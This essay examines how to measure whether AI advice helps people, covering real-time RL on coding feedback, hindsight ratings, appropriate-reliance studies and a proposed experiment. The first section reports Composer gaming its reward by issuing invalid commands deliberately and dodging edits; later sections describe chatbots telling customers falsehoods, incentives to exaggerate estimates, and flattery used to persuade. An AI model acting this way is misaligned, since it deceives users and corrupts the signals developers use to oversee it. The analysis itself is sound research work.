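In March 2026, Cursor described a similar method for Composer, a model that carries out larger programming tasks. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that they can train on users' responses and release a new version as often as every five hours. In a trial, the amount of Composer's work that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. Whether an edit survives is a better test than whether the programmer accepts it, because by then the programmer has had time to find its faults.

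Composer also learned to avoid penalties in two ways. The developers had been discarding examples that contained an invalid command, so it learned to issue one on purpose when it was likely to fail at a task. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalised for code it hadn't written. The developers noticed both problems and changed the reward. An assistant that lost reward whenever people rejected its advice might likewise learn to ask the designer how she feels about her estimate instead of committing to 140 hours.

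### Why acceptance is a better guide for code

A programmer can run the code, and a serious mistake often shows up within minutes. Composer usually gets feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. The designer won't know how long the job takes until she finishes it, which could be months after she rated the advice. Even then, a difficult client might have caused the extra hours. Someone who asks whether to leave a partner may never find out what would have happened if they had chosen differently.

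Tab also has a different purpose from an adviser. It is designed to predict what the programmer was about to do, so it is mostly meant to fit in with their plans. A high acceptance rate is good evidence that its predictions match the plan, but not that the plan is sensible. A programmer who is adding an unnecessary feature may accept every line.

In an experiment with simulated users, user reactions were a more reliable training signal when the users could see the result. Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, had small language models work through tasks each day and train each night on the attempts that seemed to have gone well, which a separate model picked out by reading the user's reaction. In an online shopping task, where the simulated user knew whether the purchase was right, four out of five models did nearly as well for two weeks as models trained on the true results.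 In customer-service tasks, where the simulated customer couldn't see whether the assistant had completed the request, 80% of the attempts the model learned from were failures for which the customer had thanked it.

The separate model had correctly identified those customers as satisfied, but the customers were wrong about what had happened. Better interpretation of users' reactions can't fix this, because a reaction can't contain information that the user didn't have. Learning from visible results wasn't a complete solution either, since the shopping models' performance declined over the following weeks as they ran short of good examples.

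Other behaviour, such as copying or sharing a reply, is harder still to interpret. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) examines these signals and separates whether people prefer a reply from whether they react to it at all. The designer might copy an email the assistant drafted for her client, but she has no reason to copy "140 hours". Training that treated every uncopied reply as bad would count that correction as a failure. Separating preference from reaction could remove this error, but the method would still aim to estimate what she prefers, and she may prefer to hear that 100 hours is fine.

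### Asking for ratings after the outcome

A developer could instead wait until people know how the advice turned out. This is slow and could expose people to real harm, so Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) simulated the outcome in *RLHS*. In their main test, a chatbot helped a customer choose between three products. The chatbot could see each product's features, but the customer couldn't. A larger language model played the customer, made a decision and compared pairs of conversations. In ordinary training it compared them straight after the decision, while in hindsight training it was first told whether the product met the customer's requirements.

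Training on immediate judgements raised customers' satisfaction but made their decisions worse. A chatbot trained this way told a customer who wanted an 8K television that two of the products had 8K resolution. The chatbot trained with hindsight correctly said that none did.

The researchers then tested two trained chatbots on 200 people. Participants rated the chatbot after deciding whether to buy, and again after buyers had learned whether the product met their requirements. True utility was zero for buying nothing and −1 for buying something unsuitable. A suitable product scored up to 1, depending on how its price compared with the cheapest suitable option. The researchers measured regret by asking buyers whether they wanted to return the product.

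| | Trained on immediate judgements | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The immediate ratings barely indicated which chatbot was better. Participants could tell them apart only once they knew what they had bought. But the experiment studied pleasant falsehoods, not disagreement, because participants were given their requirements and had no earlier opinion about the products for the chatbot to contradict.

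Hindsight works here because the simulated outcome comes from a model that doesn't see the conversation, so the chatbot can't improve that outcome by making the customer more optimistic, for example by exaggerating a television's features. Liang and colleagues argue that this protection holds even when the simulation is inaccurate, but an inaccurate simulation can still reinforce the wrong behaviour. A simulation that assumed every website takes 100 hours would penalise an assistant for correctly saying 140.

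People also see only the consequences of the choice they made. In the study, participants who bought nothing got no further information, so they couldn't find out that they had passed up a suitable product. If the designer quotes for 140 hours and loses the client to a cheaper rival, she will know that she lost the job but not that she avoided 40 hours of unpaid work.

Hindsight ratings would probably reverse the rating penalty in the designer's case. If the assistant had endorsed 100 hours, she would have good reason to mark it down after working 40 hours unpaid. If it had corrected her and she had only partly followed the advice, that would still affect her rating. She would have quoted for 114 hours and worked 26 unpaid, and she might blame the assistant for those 26 hours or remember that it had told her 140.

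### What different rewards would favour

Suppose again that the designer's estimate is 100 hours, the job will take 140, and the assistant can give one of four figures. The weights are the illustrative ones used earlier for advice between people.

| Advice | Weight of advice | Her final estimate | She moves by | Error in her final estimate | Error in the advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 hours | Undefined | 100 hours | 0 hours | 40 hours | 40 hours |
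| 110 hours | 0.50 | 105 hours | 5 hours | 35 hours | 30 hours |
| 140 hours | 0.35 | 114 hours | 14 hours | 26 hours | 0 hours |
| 180 hours | 0.25 | 120 hours | 20 hours | 20 hours | 40 hours |

Five plausible rewards pick out all four answers between them:

| What the developer rewards | Advice it favours |
|---|---|
| A rating that favours agreement | 100 hours |
| The weight of advice | 110 hours |
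| How far she moves | 180 hours |
| The accuracy of her final estimate | 180 hours |
| The accuracy of the advice | 140 hours |

When the developer rewards the weight of advice, discounting counts against useful disagreement, and the assistant does best by softening a correction until it is easy to accept. When the developer rewards how far users move towards the advice or how accurate their final judgements are, discounting gives the assistant a reason to exaggerate.

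The advice could be exaggerated beyond 180 hours. On the pooled curve from Schultze and colleagues, advice of 250 hours would get a weight of about 0.27 and bring her final estimate to 140.5 hours, which is almost perfect.

This incentive depends on people compromising. Himmelstein and Budescu found that many people either ignore advice or adopt it completely. Suppose 100 designers hear 180 hours, and 25 adopt it while 75 stay at 100. Their average weight is still 0.25 and their average estimate is 120, but each designer is wrong by 40 hours. If they hear the honest answer of 140 and 35 adopt it, the average error is 26 hours. Rewarding each person's accuracy would then favour the honest answer, but rewarding how far estimates move would still favour exaggeration.

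People who trust an assistant too much create the opposite incentive. Suppose a designer estimates 100 hours and the assistant's honest estimate is 140. If they are equally accurate and their errors are independent, the best final estimate is the average, 120. If she adopts whatever the assistant tells her, a reward for final accuracy favours saying 120, so the assistant learns to move its estimate towards hers. This would look sycophantic even though the reward did not depend on approval.

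In both cases the assistant reports the figure it expects will lead the person to the best decision, rather than the figure it believes. That may help once, but the figure is unreliable for anyone who reacts differently. A client who saw "180 hours" and believed it would think the designer's quote was far too low. Once users noticed the habit, they would discount the advice more heavily, and the assistant would have to exaggerate further to have the same effect.

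Scoring the advice against the truth removes the assistant's reason to exaggerate or soften it. An assistant that loses reward in proportion to the squared error of its estimate earns the most, on average, by reporting the mean of what it believes. But this reward doesn't measure whether the advice helps. "140 hours" gets the same score as "140 hours, because you've left out testing and revisions", even if the designer ignores the bare number and acts on the explanation.

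A developer could combine the two by requiring accuracy and rewarding better decisions only among accurate replies. Han and colleagues suggest something similar for their problem with goodbyes, rewarding predicted hearts only when a reply also scores highly for helpfulness. The assistant could then get a higher reward by explaining its 140-hour estimate well, but not by changing it to 180. The accuracy requirement would have to cover the reasons as well as the number, since an assistant could otherwise keep the honest figure and invent frightening stories about late projects. It would also need a known answer, which developers can get for the length of a finished job but not for most questions about how someone should live.

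## Measuring helpfulness by its effect on decisions

A developer who wants to reward good decisions has to measure them directly. Ratings measure *approval*, which is what people think of the advice, and uptake measures only how much they used it. Neither measures *benefit*, which is how much better people's decisions are than they would have been without the advice.

People's opinion of an assistant only weakly predicts whether they follow its advice. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' stated willingness to rely on an AI system explained about 18% of the variation in how often they followed its recommendations. Approval can be even worse at predicting whether an assistant helps. In *GAUGE* (2026), three people rated their satisfaction with 150 conversations in which AI agents carried out tasks, and their ratings were no better than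 chance at distinguishing completed tasks from failed ones. The researchers also deliberately made an agent worse, and the resulting conversation that people rated highest broke off before the agent had finished.

People can also follow advice equally often but benefit from it to different degrees. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) considers an AI system that is right on seven out of ten yes-or-no questions, and a person who follows its answer on seven. She gets all ten right if she rejects only the three wrong answers, but four right if she accepts those three and rejects three correct ones.

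### Errors corrected and right answers abandoned

On a question with two possible answers, both the user's first answer and the assistant's can be right or wrong, which gives four cases.

| | Assistant right | Assistant wrong |
|---|---|---|
| User first right | They agree, and the answer stays right | The assistant objects, and the user may abandon a right answer |
| User first wrong | The assistant objects, and the user may correct an error | They agree, and the error stands |

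The benefit of the assistant is then

net gain = errors corrected − right answers abandoned

Agreement gives the user no reason to change her answer, so it adds nothing to the net gain. But it can make her more confident in a wrong answer, so a study also needs to record her confidence.

Suppose a user gets 60 of 100 questions right on her own. A candid assistant correctly contradicts 30 of her errors but also contradicts 10 of her right answers. She follows 50% of the correct objections and 30% of the wrong ones. An agreeable assistant contradicts only 10 errors and none of her right answers, and she again follows 50% of its objections.

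| | Candid assistant | Agreeable assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Errors corrected | 15 | 5 |
| Right answers abandoned | 3 | 0 |
| Final score | 72 | 65 |
| Errors the assistant endorsed | 10 | 30 |
| Final answers that match the assistant's | 78 | 95 |

The candid assistant helps her more, although a developer who counted how often her final answers matched the advice would choose the agreeable one.

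The candid assistant would lose its advantage only if she discounted it heavily. If she reduced how often she followed its correct and wrong objections by the same proportion, its net gain would fall from 12 to 5, matching the agreeable assistant's, once she followed about 21% of the correct ones and 12.5% of the wrong ones. This comparison favours the agreeable assistant because it assumes that she still follows half of that assistant's objections. If she discounted both assistants equally, the candid one would always stay ahead.

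Even if she followed every wrong objection and only half of the correct ones, she would end with 65, the same as with the agreeable assistant.

She might also be unable to tell good objections from bad ones, and follow both at the same rate. On two-option questions, the net gain is then

net gain = follow rate × (assistant's score − user's first score)

The candid assistant is right on 80 questions and gains her 20 correct answers multiplied by the follow rate, while the agreeable one is right on 70 and gains her 10 multiplied by the follow rate. Only the assistant's accuracy matters in this case, so disagreeing more often wouldn't help her more unless the assistant was also right more often.

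The same follow rates can harm a better-informed user. Suppose she gets 90 out of 100 questions right, and the assistant is right 80% of the time whatever she answers. It will correctly contradict 8 of her errors and wrongly contradict 18 of her right answers. If she follows 50% of the correct contradictions and 30% of the wrong ones, she fixes 4 errors and abandons about 5 right answers. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) describes the same effect in language models that revise their own answers. When most first answers are right, spoiling a small share of them can cancel the gain from fixing a much larger share of the errors.

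### How people handle objections

Researchers use the term *appropriate reliance* for following AI advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) measures how often people switch to the AI's answer when it correctly disagrees with them, and how often they keep their own right answer when it wrongly disagrees. It leaves out cases where the AI agrees with the person, because those can't show whether the person relied on the AI or on themselves.

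In the study, 200 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, before and after seeing an AI system's verdict. When the AI gave no explanation, participants adopted 29.6% of its correct objections and kept 71.9% of the right answers it disputed. They therefore followed incorrect objections (28.1%) almost as often as correct ones. At those rates, the user in the worked example would end with 66 right answers after advice from the candid assistant and 65 after advice from the agreeable one.

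In the experiment, accuracy fell from 55.5% to 53.9%, partly because the researchers chose reviews on which the AI was wrong half the time. Another group saw highlights on the words behind each of the AI's verdicts. They accepted 38.9% of its correct objections and kept about as many of their right answers when it disagreed, and their accuracy rose by 2.45 percentage points.

These two rates describe how well people handle objections, but they aren't enough to rank assistants. In the worked example, the user adopts half of the correct objections from either assistant, but the candid assistant makes three times as many of them.

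Researchers haven't settled on a standard measure. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that set out to measure appropriate reliance. Ten used Schemmer and colleagues' approach. Another ten used an older approach based only on whether the final answer is right, which credits the AI's advice even when the person had already chosen that answer. Raees and Papangelis warn that people can report high trust in a system simply because it agrees with them. Twenty of the studies tested novices, so there is little evidence on people like the designer, who have experience to defend.

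Cheng, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models*, measured net gain directly. In their study, 162 people with medical training answered questions from the US medical licensing exam before and after reading an analysis from one of eight AI models. Their accuracy rose from 45.7% to 57.5%. With GPT-5.1, people corrected an error on 25.6% of questions and abandoned a right answer on 2.4%, for a net gain of 23.2 points. Gemini 2.5 Pro was more accurate than GPT-5.1 (93.4% against 86.7%) but produced a smaller net gain of 20 points. With only about 120 answers per model, the smaller gain may be due to chance.

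These participants were better than the hotel-review judges at telling good advice from bad. They corrected 36.4% of their errors when the model was right, and abandoned 10.3% of their correct answers when it was wrong. They had relevant training, read a full analysis, and saw the correct answer after each question, any of which might explain the difference.

The study also shows why the four cases are a simplification. People corrected 17.4% of their errors even when the model's answer was wrong, perhaps because they had reread the question or found a useful fact in the analysis. They also abandoned 5.6% of their right answers when the model agreed with them. A long analysis can raise doubts whatever its conclusion. One participant had correctly answered a question about a patient who could hear well, but changed the answer after reading that earwax might be causing unnoticed hearing loss.

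Two of the eight models were versions of the same small model, one before and one after direct preference optimization. They were about equally accurate. With the later version, people corrected fewer errors (10.1% of all answers against 15.1%) and abandoned fewer right answers (3.2% against 6.6%). The net gain was about 7 points with the later version and 9 with the earlier one, but there were too few answers to tell whether that difference was real. A developer could still run this comparison at every stage of training to measure effects on people's decisions that ratings don't capture.

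### More following without better judgement

A rise in accuracy doesn't necessarily mean people are judging advice better. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) had 240 people decide whether used cars were overpriced, with advice from an AI system that was right 75% of the time. Some saw only its verdict. Others also saw an explanation, separate verdicts based on the photographs and the specifications, or both.

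| | Verdict only | Separate verdicts and explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Followed correct advice | 67.8% | 77.4% |
| Overrode wrong advice | 43.8% | 35.4% |
| Right decisions | 61.8% | 66.9% |

The fuller display made people follow the AI more, whether or not it was right, and their decisions improved because it usually was. If the AI had been right only half the time, the same behaviour would have produced 55.8% right decisions with the verdict alone and 56.4% with the fuller display, almost no gain. People followed the AI more when they could see that its two partial verdicts agreed, although the researchers had chosen the cars so that agreement did not indicate accuracy.

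In every group, people would have done better by accepting all of the advice. Over the whole experiment, they overrode correct advice about twice as often as wrong advice, which looks like an uptake penalty. But Mishra and colleagues didn't record people's answers before showing them the advice. Someone who "followed" the AI may have already agreed with it, so the experiment can't show how many errors the advice corrected.

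Conversation doesn't seem to solve the problem. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people answer two-option reasoning questions and then discuss five of them with an AI assistant. In the first four discussions, the assistant argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. The researchers then measured how often it persuaded people in the fifth.

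When people learned the right answer after each discussion, they relied on the consistently right assistant 67% of the time and the consistently wrong one 21% of the time. Without this feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%. True claims were more persuasive than false ones only when people were already very confident in their answer. Flattery was the tactic most closely associated with success. An assistant could therefore get people to follow its advice more often by flattering them, without helping them any more.

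### The cost of an objection

Net gain treats objections as free, but people spend time and patience on them. Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang (2024), in *The Value of AI Advice*, measure an advisor by the improvement in a person's decisions minus a cost for every contradiction the person has to resolve. In the worked example, the candid assistant makes 40 objections for a net gain of 12, and the agreeable one makes 10 for a net gain of 5. If each objection costs as much as c wrong answers, their values are

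candid: 12 − 40c

agreeable: 5 − 10c

The candid assistant is worth more as long as c is below about 0.23. A minute of irritation is minor for the designer if it avoids 26 or 40 unpaid hours, but it may not be worthwhile for someone choosing between two nearly identical headphones. Part of the rating penalty could therefore reflect a real downside for the user, and a developer shouldn't treat all of it as bias.

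The three researchers simulated decisions about heart disease, loans and staff leaving their jobs. An advisor that commented on every case could leave people worse off than no advisor, even when it was more accurate than they were. An advisor that spoke only when it expected to add value could help people who were more accurate than the underlying model. But this method, like rewarding accepted suggestions, can encourage an advisor to stay silent with the stubborn people who most need correcting.

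### Following advice without feeling better

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence from outside the laboratory that following advice isn't the same as benefiting from it. The researchers recruited 2,302 British adults, most of whom discussed their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o for 20 minutes, while a control group talked to it about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a personal issue said they had followed the AI's advice, compared with 59.5% of the control group, whose conversations had also produced some advice.

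Despite this, the two groups' well-being was indistinguishable at the follow-up. Immediately after the conversation, people who had discussed a personal issue felt slightly worse than those who had discussed hobbies. People who followed the advice reported larger improvements than people who didn't, but this was just as true when the advice was about hobbies. Perhaps motivated people are more likely both to follow advice and to feel better.

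A person who already planned to take up running would count as following advice to run, so the 75.6% may include many people who already agreed with the advice. But people were somewhat more likely to follow advice that had surprised them, which suggests that they weren't all carrying out existing plans. This finding is also mild evidence against an uptake penalty in personal matters, though advice can surprise people without contradicting them.

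The study doesn't show that the advice was useless. It had no comparison group without AI, so both kinds of conversation might have helped. It also relied on participants' reports of their own behaviour. One conversation has only a small influence on a person's general well-being, so someone could get good advice about a difficult manager and still feel bad that month.

### An experiment that would measure both penalties

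No study has yet recorded all the data needed to measure the rating penalty, the uptake penalty and the benefit together. A study could do this by asking experienced freelancers about jobs that other people had finished. For each job, they would read the plan and judge whether the work took more or less time than the quote allowed. The questions would draw on expertise that participants care about. Because the jobs would already be finished, the researchers would know the answers, and wrong advice would not harm any client.

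Each freelancer would first give an answer and a confidence rating. The researchers would then randomly decide whether the assistant agreed or objected, and whether its tone was warm or blunt, while keeping the length and amount of reasoning the same. An assistant that objects to a right answer is always wrong, so agreement and accuracy can't vary independently on a single question, but they can over a whole session. If a user got 60 out of 100 questions right, one assistant could endorse all 60 right answers and 30 errors, while another endorsed 40 right answers and 10 errors. Both would judge 70 answers correctly, but the first would agree with 90 and the second with 50.

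The researchers would have to script the assistant's answers, because a live assistant may copy the user's mistakes. *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (2026) found that when people ranked items for survival, poor choices in their first rankings tended to reappear in the assistant's recommendations. The more of a user's errors the assistant repeated, the worse the final ranking tended to be. Another group could use a live assistant, and the researchers could randomly decide whether it saw the user's first answer.

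After giving a final answer, participants would rate how accurate and how pleasant the advice was, then rate it again after learning how long the job took. Half would learn this after every question and half only at the end, since Jones and colleagues found that feedback changed whom people relied on. Everyone would complete the same number of sessions, because in the five-day study of relationship advice by Akbulut and colleagues, people's views of how useful an assistant was depended more on repeated exposure than on whether it was personalised.

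Two comparison groups would complete the design. The first would have no AI but the same time to reconsider each answer. Without it, the researchers would credit the assistant with corrections that people would have made on their own. The second would see the advice without first recording an answer. Schoeffer and colleagues point out that people often don't form an independent view before consulting an AI, and that writing one down may anchor them to it. If this group's final answers were more accurate than those of people who recorded an answer first, recording it would be causing some of the uptake penalty.

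| What to measure | How to measure it |
|---|---|
| Rating penalty | Ratings of agreement minus ratings of objections, before the outcome is known |
| Uptake penalty | Right answers lost by following objections less than the assistant's record justified |
| Benefit | Net gain with the assistant minus net gain from a second look alone |

The rating comparison has to cover questions users first got right as well as ones they got wrong. Suppose that when users are wrong, they rate agreement 4.2 and a correct objection 3.9. When they are right, they rate agreement 4.5 and a wrong objection 3.6. The gaps are 0.3 and 0.9. Their average, 0.6, is the penalty for disagreeing, and a correct response from the assistant raises the rating by 0.3. A study of only users' errors would put the penalty at 0.3, half its true size.

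To measure the uptake penalty, the researchers need a standard for how much of the advice people should have followed. In the worked example, three quarters of the candid assistant's objections are correct. A user who knew this, and had no other way to judge the objections, should accept them all and get 80 answers right. The user in the example gets 72 right, so the uptake penalty is 8 answers.

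The sample would have to be fairly large. Detecting a fall from 50% to 40% in how often people follow correct objections would take roughly 385 such objections in each group, and more if each person answers many questions.

The same data could test whether the losses affect training. Researchers could train one reward model on the ratings given before the outcome, another on the ratings given after it and a third on net gain, then compare how each scores correct objections. If the first scored them below agreement and the other two didn't, the timing of the ratings would explain much of the problem.

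### Questions with no correct answer

Counting corrected errors can't measure the helpfulness of advice on whether to leave a job or forgive a friend. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) explains that even a known outcome is an unreliable standard, since a good decision can turn out badly. The designer might sensibly quote for 140 hours, and the client might then go bankrupt. If she regrets the quote, her regret is weak evidence about the quality of the advice.

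Random assignment helps account for luck across groups, though not for any single person. If hundreds of people get candid advice and hundreds get agreeable advice, bad luck should affect both groups about equally, so a difference in average regret would be informative. Researchers would need to ask about regret for the decision itself. Akbulut and colleagues measured only regret about what people had disclosed to the AI.

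The longest experiment in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* is a good model for this kind of study. The researchers assigned 1,400 American adults to a sycophantic, challenging or neutral AI, or to no AI. Those with an AI had 12 conversations over three weeks, mostly about possibly unwise things they had done or were considering, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The researchers recorded how helpful people found the AI, what they did with its advice and how satisfied they were with their social lives. To measure useful disagreement, a similar study could also ask people before the first conversation what they planned to do, and some months later whether they were glad of what they did.

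Researchers would have to wait before measuring helpfulness, because people's early feelings can be misleading. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), people felt better after talking to an AI designed to seek a relationship with them than after talking to one designed to avoid it. The advantage shrank over repeated sessions, and a month of use brought no improvement in their emotional or social health.

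AI can affect well-being, but the effects may be small. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), a trial at several universities, found that a programme built for that purpose slightly reduced students' loneliness and increased their sense of belonging. A few pieces of good advice about other matters would probably affect such measures even less, so a study that found no difference would need a very large sample to show that the advice was worthless.

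The user's well-being can also be the wrong thing to measure. If an assistant persuades someone to apologise to a friend, the friend may get most of the benefit, while the user has an uncomfortable evening. An assistant that told the user there was nothing to apologise for could score better on both satisfaction and short-term well-being. When studying advice about conflicts, researchers should also ask the other person how the advice affected them.
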